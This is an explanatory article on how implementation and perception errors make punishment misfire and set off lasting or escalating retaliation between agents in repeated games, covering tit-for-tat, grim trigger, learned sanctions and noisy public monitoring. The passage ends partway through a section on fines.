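# Misfired punishment and retaliation between AI agents when actions or observations contain errors

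## What is a misfired sanction, and how do errors set one off?

Agents that interact repeatedly, whether people, firms or computer programs, can keep each other cooperative through punishment. If one takes advantage of another, which game theorists call *defecting*, the other can punish it in a later interaction. A *sanction* is a response that lowers another agent's payoff because the responder judges that the other agent defected. A sanction *misfires* when its target did not intend to defect, or did not defect at all.

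Suppose two software agents, A and B, share a service. Each has agreed to send it no more than 500 requests an hour, and each can throttle the other's access. The service's operator grants B an extra 200 requests, and B uses them, but a network fault deletes the grant from A's copy of the log. A sees 700 requests from B and cuts B's access in half. B has kept to the agreement, and its own copy of the log still shows the grant. As far as B can tell, A has halved B's access for no reason, and B has a rule for punishing partners that do this.

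### The game and its two simplest punishing rules

The standard model of such dealings is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who would each gain by informing on the other. In each round two players choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, use the conventional payoffs, with A's payoff written first:

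| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does, 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Most work on the repeated game also requires that mutual cooperation give each player more than taking turns exploiting each other. These payoffs meet that condition, since mutual cooperation gives each player 3 a round and taking turns gives an average of 2.5.

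Repetition can make cooperation possible if the players do not know which round will be the last. If they knew, they would defect in that round, since no punishment could follow, then in the round before it, and so on back to the first. We therefore assume that after each round, another follows with probability *w*.

A player using grim trigger, the harshest of the simple punishing rules, cooperates until the other player's first observed defection and then defects forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) traces the rule to comments that John Nash wrote on one of the earliest experiments with the game. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation earns an expected total of 3/(1 − *w*). Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation does at least as well when *w* is at least 1/2.

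Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last observed move. A player that defects against it once and then returns to cooperating scores 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. The defection loses if 5 is less than 3 + 3*w*, which means *w* must exceed 2/3. The milder punishment needs a longer expected future to deter defection, but it lets cooperation resume with a partner that stops defecting. Tit-for-tat won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second against entrants who had seen the results of the first.

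In these calculations, nobody ever carries out the threat. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, so the threat of punishment doesn't lower their payoffs. That depends on each player doing what it meant to do and seeing what the other did. Let ε be the probability of an error per player per round. At ε = 0.01, at least one of the two players errs in about one round in fifty, and players who meant to cooperate get punished.

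### Slips and misreadings

An *implementation error* occurs when an agent intends one action and carries out another, and both agents see what it did. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study noise in this form, and Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, define the noise level as the probability that a player executes the opposite of the move it chose. Here two tit-for-tat players meet, and A slips in round 2:

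| Round | A plays | B plays | Payoffs | What A believes | What B believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 | Both cooperated | Both cooperated |
| 2 | D (meant C) | C | 5, 0 | "I defected by accident" | "A defected" |
| 3 | C | D | 0, 5 | "B is punishing my accident" | "I am punishing A's defection" |

The players hold identical records of who did what. They differ only about A's intention, which A alone knows. B's sanction is a misfire even though B has read every move correctly, and A is in a position to understand why it came. (Tit-for-tat makes no use of that understanding: in round 4, A copies B's defection.)

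A *perception error* occurs when an agent carries out the action it intended but the other agent records it wrongly. This time nobody slips, and A misreads B's move in round 2:

| Round | A plays | B plays | Payoffs | What A believes | What B believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 | Both cooperated | Both cooperated |
| 2 | C | C | 3, 3 | "B defected" | Both cooperated |
| 3 | D | C | 5, 0 | "I am punishing B's defection" | "A defected without cause" |

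A has recorded that B defected first, in round 2, while B has recorded that A defected first, in round 3. Each has a complete and consistent history in which the other is the offender, so neither sees any reason to make amends. Boerlijst and colleagues analyze how this affects contrite tit-for-tat, a variant of tit-for-tat that accepts punishment for its own wrongful defections without retaliating. The rule recovers quickly when a player defects by mistake, because that player knows it is in the wrong. After a single misreading, however, each player goes on to count all its own defections as justified and all the other's as unprovoked, so neither accepts punishment without retaliating.

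In round 2 of the second table, A received 3 points, which it could not have received if B had defected. A player that sees its own payoffs exactly and immediately cannot misread its partner's move, so perception errors require payoffs that are delayed or noisy. In a model by Jonathan Bendor, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a random amount changes the payoff of a player whose partner has defected, and the player has to infer its partner's move from what it received. If the same random change applies to the payoff for mutual cooperation, a large enough reduction makes a cooperating partner look like a defector.

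Outside the model, it can be hard to tell which kind of error has occurred. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, 2002) gives the example of an e-mail that goes unanswered because a local network has broken down. The person waiting thinks "next time, I will make him wait as well". If the other person knows that the network was down, both agree that no reply came, and the case is an implementation error. If he believes that his reply went out, their histories differ, and it is a perception error. Van Lange and colleagues treat both as noise, which they define as a gap between intended and actual outcomes that the actor knows about and the partner does not. They also recount a case from Wu and Axelrod in which a South Korean airliner strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake. Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people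 aboard, and Cold War tension escalated sharply for a short time. Both sides could agree that the aircraft had been in Soviet airspace, so the error was in the action and not in how it was observed.

Errors can cause misfires when they make cooperation come out as defection or look like it. The opposite errors let defectors off. Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, flips every action with the same probability, whether it is cooperation or defection. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) instead assumes that would-be cooperators sometimes fail, for lack of resources for example, while defections always succeed. The direction of the errors affects what one can conclude about punishment. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025), which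 studies people who help others according to their reputation, lists costly punishment as ineffective under implementation errors and effective under perception errors. But its perception error is a defection that passes for cooperation, so the result does not carry over to cooperators mistaken for defectors.

### What the sanction consists of

The only sanction available in the two-move game is to withdraw cooperation, which is the same act as the offence. When A defects in round 3 of the second table, B sees a D with nothing to mark it as punishment. Withdrawing cooperation doesn't lower the punisher's payoff in the round when it happens. If the target is still cooperating, the punisher's payoff rises from 3 to 5 while the target's falls from 3 to 0. Any loss to the punisher comes later, if the target retaliates.

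In other settings, agents punish through a *separate penalty action* that also reduces their own score. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, placed learning agents in a simulated field of berries, some of them taboo, and gave each agent a punishing beam. When one agent hits another with the beam, the user loses 20 points and the target loses 35. An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked by a change of colour that only the other agents can see. Whoever hits a marked agent collects the 35 points the target loses, for a net gain of 15. A just punishment therefore reduces the group's total by 20 points, while a misfire reduces it by 55, of which the punisher loses 20. That gives agents a reason to aim carefully. Because agents cannot see their own marks, an agent that is hit gets no direct sign of whether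 it deserved the punishment.

A *graded penalty* varies in size. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses games in which a first hit from a beam freezes the target for 25 time steps and leaves a mark. A marked target that is hit again loses 10 points and is removed from the game for 25 steps. The mark fades if 50 steps pass without another hit, so one stray shot does limited harm. Gradual tit-for-tat instead keeps a running count, adding one more defection to its punishment each time its partner exploits it, and then cooperates twice to restore cooperation. A partner that slips once in a hundred rounds would receive one round of punishment for its first accident and ten for its tenth.

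A separate penalty also keeps punishment from being confused with offence, provided that everyone knows which acts are penalties. Vinitsky and colleagues build this condition into their formal definition, in which all players have common knowledge of which events are sanctions. Their own example, one driver honking at another, suggests that this is a strong assumption. Drivers honk both to rebuke and to warn, and a driver who hears a warning may feel rebuked. He may then feel guilty, or he may feel angry at being accused, in which case he is likely to honk back.

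### Written rules and learned policies

Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and rules that compare payoffs are *engineered* sanctions, meaning that a designer specified the condition and the response. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) describes a family of methods in which an individual decides whether to punish by comparing its own payoff with the average among its neighbours. Bad luck alone could set off such a rule. The advantage of engineered sanctions is that a designer who knows the error rate can work out the misfires in advance. Against a partner that always means to cooperate but slips at ε = 0.01, tit-for-tat will punish about once in a hundred rounds. Hutter makes the error rate an input to his rule, and suggests that an agent that does not know the rate can estimate it from how often its own actions differ from what it intended. That estimate would include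 slips but not misreadings.

*Learned* sanctions come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. In the experiment by Köster and colleagues, the environment marks the offenders, and the agents learn only whether and how to punish them. In the experiment by Vinitsky and colleagues, the agents must also learn what counts as an offence. Each agent trains a classifier, a network that predicts from past sanctions whether the group would disapprove of the behaviour the agent observes. The agent gains extra reward for punishing when the classifier puts the chance of disapproval at one half or more, and loses reward for punishing when the chance is lower.

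The same four sources of error affect both kinds of sanction, in different ways:

| Source of error | Engineered sanction | Learned sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | A partner's move flips with probability ε, and the rule punishes as written | Agents try actions at random while they learn, and some of the penalties hit cooperators |
| Noisy sensors | A misread move or a blurred payoff meets the rule's condition | The agent judges from an image or some other indirect sign of past conduct |
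| Delayed or lost messages | A grant or a reply never reaches the partner's record | An agent that sees few of the group's sanctions learns a less exact standard |
| A cooperative partner that looks different | An agent that uses its whole daily quota in one burst at night breaks an hourly limit | The agent has only seen the group approve of one way of cooperating |

The indirect signs can be misleading. In the berry-planting game of Vinitsky and colleagues, agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted, which lets others see who has been working. Eating a berry can turn an agent grey. Grey agents are typically free-riders, but an agent that planted a moment ago and then ate may look like one.

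Random actions also do more lasting damage to a learned sanction than to a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat, because errors in the training record can change the policy. An exploratory shot is not strictly a sanction, since no judgement lies behind it, but neither the target nor a classifier trained on the record of who hit whom can tell the difference. Köster and colleagues stress that the mistakes in their simulation arise from the learning itself, with no noise added from outside. When Vinitsky and colleagues kept training the classifier to the end in one of their games, the group's return rose quickly and then decayed. They could not establish the cause. Their suggestions include that the agents may have stopped free-riding faster than they stopped punishing, so that stray penalties kept hitting cooperators until the classifier learned to recommend them, and that the classifier may have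 forgotten offences that no longer occurred. In their main experiments, they froze the classifier partway through training.

The partner that looks different is the hardest of the four cases to classify. In the planting game, each colour of berry grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so a group does best by settling on one colour. Half the agents get double the reward from red berries and the other half from green. In a group that has settled on red, an agent that plants green does the same work as its neighbours but is more likely to be punished. Whether that is a misfire depends on what counts as defecting, because planting green does slow the red crop. The case for calling it a misfire is stronger in groups that settled on blue, which no agent prefers, because an agent there can be punished for planting the berry that half the group would rather eat.

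## How does one error turn into lasting retaliation?

Two tit-for-tat players can fall into retaliation after a single slip while each follows its rule exactly. Take the match in which A defects by accident in round 2, and carry it on for a few rounds:

| Round | A plays | B plays | Payoffs | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | D (meant C) | C | 5, 0 | A slips |
| 3 | C | D | 0, 5 | A copies B's C, B copies A's D |
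| 4 | D | C | 5, 0 | A copies B's D, B copies A's C |
| 5 | C | D | 0, 5 | The same again, with the roles reversed |

In round 3, B copies A's accidental defection from round 2, while A copies B's cooperation. In round 4, A copies B's defection and B copies A's cooperation. These two chains of copying don't affect each other, so the players take turns exploiting each other until another error occurs. Each player alternates between 5 points and 0, averaging 2.5 a round, half a point less than before the error.

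A second error can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In round 6, A is due to defect and B is due to cooperate. If A slips, both cooperate and continue to do so. If B slips, both defect, and from then on each copies the other's defection for 1 point a round. The two slips are equally likely, so when the alternation ends, it leads to mutual defection half the time.

### The long run of tit-for-tat

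A Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one, gives the exact long-run result. The state is the pair of moves in the last round, with A's move first. Each player copies the other's last move and carries out the opposite with probability ε:

| Last round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | (1−ε)² | ε(1−ε) | ε(1−ε) | ε² |
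| **CD** | ε(1−ε) | ε² | (1−ε)² | ε(1−ε) |
| **DC** | ε(1−ε) | (1−ε)² | ε² | ε(1−ε) |
| **DD** | ε² | ε(1−ε) | ε(1−ε) | (1−ε)² |

Each row and each column sums to 1, because (1−ε)² + 2ε(1−ε) + ε² = 1. If the four states are equally likely in one round, the chance of finding the pair in CC in the next round is 1/4 times the sum of the CC column, which is 1/4. The same holds for the other three states, so all four remain equally likely. When ε is strictly between 0 and 1, the pair can move from any state to any other, so this is the only long-run distribution, and the state probabilities approach it whatever the first moves were.

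Each player thus cooperates in half of all rounds and earns (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 on average. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, give the general formula, which is the simple average of the four payoffs. Two players who toss a coin in every round would earn the same, as *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* also notes. Compared with constant mutual cooperation, each player loses 0.75 a round on average. Mutual defection accounts for 0.5 of that, because the pair spends a quarter of its time there and each player loses 2 a round. The rest comes from the half of the time the pair spends alternating, when each player loses 0.5 a round.

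Perception errors produce the same table as action errors. A tit-for-tat player's next move depends only on what it recorded, so misreading its partner's move with probability ε leads to the wrong move as often as slipping with probability ε. The distinction matters for rules such as contrite tit-for-tat, which take account of who was at fault.

Lasting retaliation also requires both players to retaliate. Imhof and colleagues calculate what tit-for-tat earns against a partner that always intends to cooperate. With the payoffs used here and small ε, tit-for-tat gets approximately 3 + ε and its partner approximately 3 − 4ε, or 3.01 and 2.96 at ε = 1%. Tit-for-tat punishes as strictly as before, but its partner doesn't retaliate, so each slip by the partner leads to only one round of punishment.

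### Why rarer errors only delay the damage

At ε = 1%, two tit-for-tat players cooperate for about 50 rounds before the first error, take turns defecting for about 50 more, and then either return to cooperation or defect together for another 50 or so. Mutual defection usually leads back to taking turns, so the average gap between two cooperative spells is about 150 rounds. Errors break up cooperation, and only errors end the retaliation, so at ε = 0.1% all of these spells are ten times as long. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) describe the general pattern in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*. Without errors, two players following fixed rules end up in a repeating loop, and errors let them escape it after on the order of 1/ε rounds.

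The proportions do not change because each error causes more defections when errors are rarer. Let *d* be the probability that a given line of copying has a defection in this round. It has one in the next round if the defection is copied correctly or if cooperation is copied wrongly, which has probability ε + (1−2ε)*d*. The factor 1−2ε is the player's reciprocity, which *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) defines as how much more likely a player is to cooperate after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. For error-free tit-for-tat, the factor is 1, and a mistaken defection would be copied forever. With errors, the effect of one slip is multiplied by 1−2ε each round, which adds up to 1/(2ε) defections. One slip therefore leads to an average of 50 defections at ε = 1%, including itself, and 500 at ε = 0.1%. The error rate times the number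 of defections per error is always one half.

This long-run figure is too pessimistic for short matches. Starting from cooperation, each player cooperates in round *t* with probability ½ + ½(1−2ε)^*t*. At ε = 1%, that is 68% in round 50 and 57% in round 100. In a ten-round match, most pairs never see an error. In Section 1's error-free calculation, tit-for-tat deters a single defection only if *w*, the chance of a further round, exceeds 2/3, which means an expected match of more than three rounds. So in matches of a handful to a few dozen rounds, tit-for-tat deters defection and errors do little damage.

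The order of play also affects how an error spreads. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, studies a game in which players take turns, each reacting to the other's last move. The two agents sharing a service would probably interact this way, since B can throttle A as soon as A has throttled B. In such a game, each move copies the one before it, so after one accidental defection, every later move is a defection until the next error. The players go straight to mutual defection without first alternating between cooperation and defection. In the long run, the pair spends about half its time in mutual cooperation and half in mutual defection, for an average of about 2 points.

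### Grim trigger under error

A grim-trigger player defects permanently once its opponent defects, so a single error ends cooperation. Two grim-trigger players are still cooperating after *t* rounds only if neither has made an error, which has probability (1−ε)^(2*t*) when each player errs with probability ε per round. At ε = 1% and *t* = 100, this is 0.99^200, or about 13%. At that error rate, half of all pairs have stopped cooperating by round 35.

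Tit-for-tat loses cooperation at much the same speed, since in both cases the first slip ends it. The difference lies in what follows. Tit-for-tat players settle at 2.25 points, while grim-trigger players fall to about 1.03, the payoff for mutual defection plus a little from accidental cooperation. The table gives expected points per round at ε = 1%:

| Expected length of match | Two tit-for-tat players | Two grim-trigger players |
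|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 rounds | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 rounds | 2.3 | 1.1 |

Some authors define grim trigger as cooperating if both players cooperated in the last round and defecting otherwise. This version can recover, but only if both players cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens once in 10,000 rounds at ε = 1%. Cooperation then lasts about 50 rounds before the next slip, so the pair cooperates 0.5% of the time. Tit-for-tat also outscored grim trigger in the simulations of the turn-taking game in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*. Pairs that always tried to cooperate scored 190.0, tit-for-tat pairs 104.5, grim-trigger pairs 28.1 and pairs that always defected 10.0.

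### Does a longer memory help?

Tit-for-tat is a *reactive* rule, meaning that it uses only the partner's last move. *Memory-one* rules can use both players' last moves, so they include reactive rules. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* lists how often each of the sixteen deterministic memory-one rules cooperates with a copy of itself as errors become vanishingly rare. The rate approaches 1/2 for tit-for-tat and 0 for grim trigger. It approaches 1 for three rules: unconditional cooperation, win-stay lose-shift, and a rule that defects only after both players have defected.

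The speed of recovery therefore depends on how a rule uses its memory. When one of two win-stay, lose-shift players slips, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the one after. Imhof and colleagues approximate each player's payoff as 3 − 5ε, or 2.95 at ε = 1%, so here the loss does shrink with the error rate. Players using the last-round version of grim trigger have the same information but spend almost all their time in mutual defection.

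Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, study how errors affect whole populations. Players on a network play repeated games with their neighbours and tend to copy the neighbours who earn most. A player who cooperates gives up *c*, and its partner gains *b*. Cooperation makes up more than half of behaviour when *b*/*c* exceeds a threshold. On a network where the threshold is 10 for single games, the paper's formula lowers it to 3.4 for endlessly repeated games without errors if players choose among deterministic reactive rules, and to 1.9 if they choose among deterministic memory-one rules.

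Any error returns the reactive rules to 10, the same value as when players meet only once. This fits tit-for-tat, whose cooperation with itself drops from 100% to 50% as soon as ε exceeds zero. The memory-one rules keep their advantage at low error rates, but when errors are frequent enough, repetition makes cooperation harder than in single games. At high error rates, the reactive rules support cooperation better than the memory-one rules do. The model lets players change their rules only after interactions long enough to reach their long-run averages. It therefore leaves out the first 50 or so rounds, in which tit-for-tat still does well, and it measures how hard it is for cooperation to spread, not how quickly it decays between two players.

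Evolved rules can also lose cooperation at low error rates. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) simulates populations in which new memory-one strategies appear by mutation and every probability of cooperating must lie between ε and 1−ε. These populations lose efficiency in some games once ε reaches about 1%.

A rule that remembers two rounds can respond to errors in more ways than a rule that remembers one. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, ignores an isolated slip, and *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* bases the theoretical case for two-round memory mainly on this kind of robustness. Yi and colleagues searched all deterministic rules with one or two rounds of memory for those that restore cooperation with a copy of themselves, profit from unconditional cooperators and never fall into a loop in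 which a partner exploits them repeatedly. They found none with one round of memory and four among the 65,536 with two.

### When retaliation grows

In the two-move game, every defection is the same size, so retaliation can repeat or become permanent but cannot become more severe. It can become more severe if players choose how much cooperation to withdraw or how large a penalty to impose.

If the first error does 1 unit of harm and each reply does *r* times as much harm as the player has just suffered, the replies do *r*, *r*², *r*³ and so on. When *r* is below 1, the replies fade away and the total harm, including the error, is 1/(1−*r*). With *r* = 0.8, the total is five times the harm of the first error. With *r* = 1, every reply is as large as the error and the exchange never ends. With *r* = 1.2, the tenth reply is about six times as severe as the error, and the total harm by then is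 about 32 units. The formula 1/(1−*r*) also applies to noisy tit-for-tat, where *r* = 1−2ε gives the 1/(2ε) defections per slip.

The two players need not have the same *r*. André and Day (2007), in *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy*, model partners who repeatedly give each other some amount of a resource, each adjusting its gift to the other's last one. They call the slope of this adjustment a player's *responsiveness*. If the product of the two slopes exceeds 1, an agreement between the players is unstable, and any disturbance grows until it reaches the limit of what they can do. A restrained player can therefore make up for an aggressive one. If A returns 1.5 times the harm it suffers and B returns 0.6 times, the product is 0.9 and the retaliation slowly dies out. An error by B that does 1 unit of harm then leads to 25 units in all.

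In *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wahl and Nowak (1999) study a noisy prisoner's dilemma in which players can offer any level of cooperation from none to full. Under a linear reactive rule, a player's next offer is a fixed amount plus *r* times its partner's last offer. They find that the cooperative rules that resist invasion by defectors are optimistic (they open with a high offer), generous (they always offer more than the partner just did), and uncompromising (they offer full cooperation only if the partner does).

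For a linear rule, generosity and refusal to compromise together put *r* between 0 and 1. If full cooperation is 1, a rule that never offers more than 1, but offers more than its partner whenever the partner offers less than 1, must answer a full offer with a full offer. When the partner holds back an amount *h*, the rule holds back *rh*, which is less than *h* only if *r* is below 1. Two players with *r* between 0 and 1 will therefore damp an error, while two with *r* above 1 would turn a small shortfall into a complete breakdown of cooperation.

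Wahl and Nowak also give a necessary condition for cooperation to emerge, *b*(1−ε) > *c*, where *b* is the benefit of cooperation, *c* its cost and ε the error rate. This condition is weak. If the benefit is twice the cost, it rules out only error rates of one half or more, and at ε = 1% it fails only when the benefit barely exceeds the cost. Meeting it does not make cooperation last, because generous players generally give way to even more cooperative ones, which eventually give way to defectors. Later work disputes how much of this is due to noise. In the model of *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a generous strategy earns the most against its own kind and remains open to invasion by uncooperative ones, with or without errors. Generosity spreads in this model because it raises contributions.

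*r* can exceed 1 even when neither player means to escalate, because it is the share of perceived harm that a player means to return, multiplied by the ratio of perceived to actual harm. Suppose A and B both want to return exactly the harm they receive, but both overestimate it by 20%, so *r* is 1.2. A accidentally takes 10 points from B. B believes it has lost 12 and takes 12 from A. A believes it has lost 14.4 and takes 14.4 from B. Each believes that its own replies are proportionate and that the other's are 44% larger than the harm that provoked them. Players who mean to return only 80% of the harm are safer, since they would have to overestimate it by more than 25% before retaliation grew.

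Such a bias can come from symmetric noise. If each payoff is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low, a player that treats every shortfall as harm but ignores every windfall will perceive an average of half a point of harm per round from a harmless partner.

Retaliation stops escalating when a player has no harsher response available. In the game of offers, a player can at most stop cooperating, and an agent that throttles another's access can at most cut it off. Where sanctions are separate penalties, the limit is the largest penalty the system allows, which may do far more harm than any single defection could.

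Given these risks, a designer might choose *r* well below 1 and accept some loss of reciprocity. In the example that André and Day simulate, a gift of *u* adds 2*u* to the partner's payoff and subtracts *u*² from the giver's. Their stability condition makes the gift equal to the responsiveness, so partners with a responsiveness of 0.8 give 0.8 each and earn 0.96, compared with 1 for partners who match each other fully. They lose 4% of the payoff, but the total harm from an error is at most five times the original harm. In their model, however, evolution does not maintain this compromise, because mutants can invade at every responsiveness except 1, where the effects of an error never die out.

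That analysis assumes that partners settle into an agreement without errors. With errors, André and Day expect selection to favour players that move only part of the way from their own last gift towards their partner's. If both move a tenth of the way and one misreads a gift as smaller than it was, both end up giving less by a twentieth of the size of the error. If both instead copied each other's last gift exactly, they would give less by half the size of the error on average, until another error occurred.

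## Why keep punishing when the evidence may be wrong?

Where deliberate defection is rare, most of the defections that a player observes are errors. Suppose that 1% of all acts are deliberate defections and that players misread 5% of the acts they observe, in both directions. Out of 10,000 acts:

| | Looks like defection | Looks like cooperation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate defection** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
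| **Cooperation** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 observed defections, 95 are real, or about 16%. Bayes' rule, which combines the strength of the evidence with how common defection was to begin with, gives the same figure:

P(defected, given that it looked like defection) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

A player that reads 95% of acts correctly and sanctions every defection it observes will see 84% of its sanctions misfire. If it misread only 1% of acts, half of its sanctions would still misfire.

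At these rates, a player who punished only partners who had probably defected would never act on a single observation. A partner who knew this could defect occasionally, taking 5 points instead of 3, at no risk. The policy would not deter these defections until they made up 5% of all acts, the rate at which an observed defection is as likely to be real as not.

The threat of a sanction deters a player because defecting raises its chance of being sanctioned. A player that sanctions every defection it observes will sanction a defector 95% of the time and a cooperator 5% of the time, so defecting raises the risk by 90 percentage points. A sanction that takes more than 2/0.9, or about 2.2, points from its target therefore outweighs the 2 points gained by defecting, however rare defection is in the population. Sanctions also affect how common defection is. The better the threat works, the fewer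 real defections there are and the larger the share of sanctions that misfire, reaching 100% if the threat deters everyone.

### Price wars in which nobody cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in this situation. The firms agree to produce less than they would in competition, which keeps the price up. They can't see how much each other produces, only the market price, which depends on total output and on random changes in demand. A low price may therefore mean that a rival secretly overproduced or that demand fell. The firms keep to their quotas while the price stays above a trigger level. When it falls below that level, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then go back to the quotas.

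If the firms choose the quotas, the trigger and the length of the price war well, no firm gains by overproducing, so none does. Every price war then follows a fall in demand, and every firm can work this out. They still go through with it because once a firm expects the others to expand their output, its own best response is to expand too. In the same way, a player in the prisoner's dilemma whose partner is about to defect does better to defect, scoring 1 point instead of 0. If low prices did not lead to price wars, firms would profit from overproducing.

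The arrangement has a weak point, which is that all the firms would be better off calling the war off. If they could meet after each fall in price and agree to forget it, they would have the same reason to do so every time, and the threat would be empty. The model works only if the firms cannot make such agreements, or if each believes that one pardon would end the cartel. (Pricing algorithms, which a later section takes up, raise similar questions without any meetings.)

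### What shared punishment costs

The cartel is a case of *public monitoring*, in which all players see the same imperfect signal. A two-player version makes it possible to calculate how much the players lose from misfires. After each round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players may see an alarm. It appears with probability *f* if both cooperated (the false alarm rate) and with probability *d* if one defected (the detection rate). The alarm does not show who defected, so the punishment falls on both players.

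Let *S* be the number of points that each player expects to lose in later rounds when the alarm sounds. A player that defects gains *G* now and raises the chance of the alarm from *f* to *d*. The threat deters it if

(*d* − *f*)·*S* ≥ *G*, so *S* must be at least *G*/(*d* − *f*).

Two players who always cooperate still hear false alarms, which cost each of them *f*·*S* per round on average. With the smallest punishment that deters, and with *R* as the payoff for mutual cooperation, the best that each can earn is

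*R* − *G*·*f*/(*d* − *f*).

In the game used here, *R* is 3 and *G* is 5 − 3 = 2. If *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the punishment must take away 2.5 points, and each player earns 2.75 a round instead of 3. The result goes back to Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991), and Wolitzky derives it for a similar game in *Lectures 5—6* (2024), notes for a course at MIT. No equilibrium in which the two players always act alike can give them a higher payoff.

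The harshest punishment available is permanent mutual defection, which lowers each player's payoff by 1.75 points a round for an expected *w*/(1 − *w*) further rounds, where *w* is the chance of another round. The total expected loss must be at least 2.5 points, so *w* must be at least 10/17, or about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger without errors.

Players with a longer future than this do badly if they end cooperation at every alarm. Wolitzky's remedy is a "tolerant" grim trigger, under which an alarm ends cooperation with some probability and otherwise has no effect. The players need a shared random draw, so that they switch together:

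| Chance of another round (*w*) | Average payoff if every alarm ends cooperation | Share of alarms that need to end it | Average payoff with that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 2.75 | 100% | 2.75 |
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 16% | 2.75 |
| 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.4% | 2.75 |

Players who expect a longer match can punish less often, but they lose more each time cooperation breaks down, so more patience does not raise their maximum payoff. Punishments of fixed length would work equally well, and for very patient players each alarm would trigger about one and a half rounds of mutual defection.

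The formula also shows which improvements to the signal are worth having. The loss depends on how many times likelier an alarm is after a defection than after cooperation, that is, on the ratio *d*/*f*:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Punishment needed | Best payoff | Smallest *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 2.98 | 0.53 |
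| 0.5 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 2.96 | 0.68 |

An alarm that misses half of all defections but rarely sounds by mistake leaves the players better off than one that catches 90% but has a false alarm rate of 10%, although each punishment must be heavier. When an alarm is no more than twice as likely after a defection as after cooperation, false alarms cancel the whole gain from cooperating, and no punishment triggered by the alarm is worthwhile.

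The best payoff also depends on how often the players check for complaints. Abreu and colleagues separated the effect of checking more often from the effect of greater patience, which are equivalent when players see everything. Suppose payoffs are measured in points per day, and complaints arrive at an average rate of 0.1 a day if both players cooperate and 0.9 a day if one defects. If the players check once a day and punish whenever there has been a complaint, the best payoff is 2.62. If they check every hour, it rises to 2.75, because they can then tell a day with one complaint from a day with three.

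Now suppose the evidence is good news, such as finished jobs, which arrive at a rate of 3 a day if both players cooperate and 0.5 a day if one defects. The players punish when no job has arrived since the last check. With daily checks, the best payoff is 2.82. With hourly checks, nothing arrives in 88% of hours even when both cooperate, against 98% when one defects. The formula then gives a loss of about 18 points, far more than the 2 points at stake, so cooperation fails. An hour without a finished job is very weak evidence of defection, and players who punish it will be punishing most of the time.

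Wolitzky describes a similar result by Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) for a cartel of two firms that observe a noisy average price. As the firms adjust their output more often, each price reading contains less information, and collusion in which both firms act alike eventually becomes impossible. This limits how far Green and Porter's price wars can hold a cartel together when firms can easily change their output.

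### Moving the loss to the suspect

In all these cases, punishment hurts both players. If the signals showed who had probably deviated, the players could instead transfer points from the suspect to the other player. Suppose each player has a separate alarm that sounds with probability *d* = 0.9 if that player defected and *f* = 0.1 if it cooperated. In Wolitzky's scheme, a player whose alarm has sounded pays the other a fine of *G*/(*d* − *f*), here 2.5 points, and any refusal to pay leads to permanent mutual defection.

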